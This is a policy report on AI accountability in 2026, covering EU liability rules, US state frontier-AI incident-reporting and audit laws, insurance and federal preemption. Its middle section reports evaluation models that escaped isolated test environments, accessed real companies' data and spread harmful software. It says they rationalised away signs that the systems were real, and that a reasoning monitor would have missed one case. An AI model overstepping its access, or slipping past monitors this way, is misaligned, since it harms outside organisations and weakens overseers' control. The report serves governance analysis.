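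The European Parliament debated the question in October 2026. According to Stanciuc, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act punishes companies and does not compensate their victims, which a liability law would do. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. The Directive does not cover a model that a company has neither released nor put into service, and it compensates only individuals, so a business that an AI agent hacked during a test could not claim compensation under it.

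A cheaper reform would be to extend only the Directive's disclosure rule to claims for financial or reputational harm. Claimants would still have to prove fault or a breach of contract, so companies would not have to insure against every wrong answer. But a company in Air Canada's position would have to tell the court what kind of system its chatbot was and how the company had tested it.

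## US state laws on incident reports and outside audits

Three American states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers accountable to public bodies. The laws are meant to alert governments to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike Europe's product liability rules, they do not provide for compensation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its audits begin in 2028.

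### What the three laws require

All three laws cover "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. An airline or hospital that only uses such a model has no duties under these laws.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It can black out trade secrets and security details. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

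The company decides what its framework says. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage these risks. But once a company has published a framework, it can be fined for breaking it. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing a new coding model. Only California's attorney general can take such an accusation to court.

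A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
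| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

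The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York dropped the ban and cut the penalties in an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026.

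Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let them report problems anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on more general whistleblower laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's law included whistleblower protection and outside audits.

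### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 24 July, it found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

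The models had been taking part in security exercises against invented companies. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left a connection open. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

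In July, Anthropic described the incidents as mainly operational failures and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, it revised this explanation, judging that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

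The September account added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic's first search had missed. Preparing for an outside review helped the company find it before the review began. Anthropic had gathered more records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

METR could question the company under a contract that gave it access to records and allowed employees to share confidential information. The contract ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees. This makes METR less dependent on records that the company selects. In Bovens's terms, METR can hear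 an account and question it, but it cannot impose penalties, so any formal consequences would have to come from a court or regulator.

### Would the laws have required a report?

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
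- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

California's law was the only one in force, and it probably did not require Anthropic to report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. Whether the fourth applies is less clear. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, but one of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the harmful-software incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A regulator could call that deception. Anthropic could answer that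 the model misread the evidence and was not trying to evade its monitors.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would probably have been the same there. The shorter deadline would not have mattered, because it applies only to incidents that a company must report. New York's original law might have covered the events, because its definition of an incident included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls if the failure gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

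OpenAI's case was more serious because its models broke out of their test environment. But a California official, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the three laws would require one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

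The public may learn little even when a company files a report, because all three states exempt the reports from their public records laws and publish only annual, anonymised summaries. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review reports but gives it no express power to question the company. New York's new office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to ask for information about near misses without another law.

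### What an auditor can examine

An incident report depends on the company finding the incident and deciding that it qualifies. An auditor can check whether the company looked properly. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues divided auditing into three layers: the company's governance, the model before release, and the applications built on it.

The Anthropic incidents show what each layer of auditing might reveal. A governance audit would examine who had to confirm that the test environment was sealed and why nobody monitored the tests as they ran. A model audit would test how readily Claude explains away signs of real harm. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, the model that had released the harmful software was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. An application audit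 would check Anthropic's claim that the safeguards in its released products would have blocked most of this behaviour.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. The audits mainly cover the governance layer. Each year, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor would examine a model's test results where the framework calls for them, but the law does not require new tests or a check on whether a chatbot gives customers correct answers.

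The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but can redact it, and the attorney general has a right only to a redacted copy. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report could help an attacker. Letting a few state officials read the full report on the developer's premises would be safer, because otherwise the developer decides what its regulator can see.

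The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field is too new to have settled standards for frontier AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If reports stated their level, readers would know how far to trust a clean one. An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents the company chose could easily have missed Anthropic's fourth incident, since Anthropic's own search missed it.

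### When the client pays the auditor

Financial auditing has long had the same problem, because companies pay the firms that audit them. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the consulting work that auditors can sell to companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the companies still pay for their audits.

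Illinois has adopted some safeguards for auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, and the law creates no body to inspect the auditors' work. Audit firms have only a handful of possible clients, so a firm that loses one could lose much of its business.

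The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. An AI company's controls are harder to judge than smoke is to measure, which gives an AI auditor more room to be lenient. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

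### What insurers exclude and require

An insurer has a stronger motive than an auditor to judge a risk correctly, because it loses money if it judges wrongly. Some insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose policy has such a clause would have to pay for that harm out of its own funds or buy separate cover.

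In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer separate insurance against claims caused by faulty AI tools. Armilla first assesses how well the tool works, and the policy pays only if performance later falls below that level, for instance if a chatbot that was right 95% of the time drops to 85%. This gives deployers a reason to measure reliability, but the policy doesn't cover the expected 5% of errors, so a customer harmed by one has to seek compensation from the deployer. Insurance is also a poor check on catastrophes, since the losses could exceed any policy's limit.

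### The case for covering only severe harm

These laws do not require companies to report everyday wrong answers or most of the harms in the lawsuits against AI companies. Air Canada's false statement about refunds cost one passenger a few hundred dollars. The deaths in the suits against OpenAI were far graver, but even if the families prove their claims, the laws would probably not have required a report. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has not escaped its developer's control in the ordinary sense, and 60 deaths linked to separate conversations would not easily count as the single incident that the definition of catastrophic risk requires.

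There are good reasons to start with severe harm. If a chatbot handled a billion conversations a day and one in a thousand contained a significant error, a duty to report every error would produce a million reports a day, and officials could miss a serious one. Someone who loses a refund can complain or sue, but no court could undo an attack that killed thousands, and the company might not have enough money to compensate the survivors. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation.

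Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that SB 53 leaves out disinformation, discrimination and systems that governments use to score people. A law on catastrophes doesn't have to cover these, but other laws should. Consumer protection law already covers some everyday harm, as the suits by eight states against OpenAI show. Regulators could also ask large providers for yearly figures on complaints, corrections and refunds, which would reveal a common error without a report on each case.

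The laws' treatment of near misses is harder to defend. Catastrophes are rare, so a government that wants to prevent them has to learn from events that could have been much worse, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. Yet three of the four categories in the AI laws require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception. The laws were meant to warn governments about events such as a model entering strangers' computers and happening to do little damage, but in 2026 governments learned of such events because companies chose to publish them.

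### Federal attempts to override the states

AI companies have long complained that every state could set different rules. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, the White House issued an executive order that, according to IAPP, sought to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop New York from completing the RAISE Act or Illinois from passing SB 315. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace the state laws.

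Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they amount to a de facto national standard. On incident reports, the second description is more accurate, since a company that meets the 72-hour deadline will meet all three states' deadlines. The main differences are that Illinois's law requires outside audits and New York's has no whistleblower protection.

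A single federal law would be simpler, but its value would depend on what it required. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues against copying California's law because that law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. All three states let their authorities accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, but Illinois allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. If Congress copied SB 53 without expressly overriding state laws, developers would still need an outside audit in Illinois.
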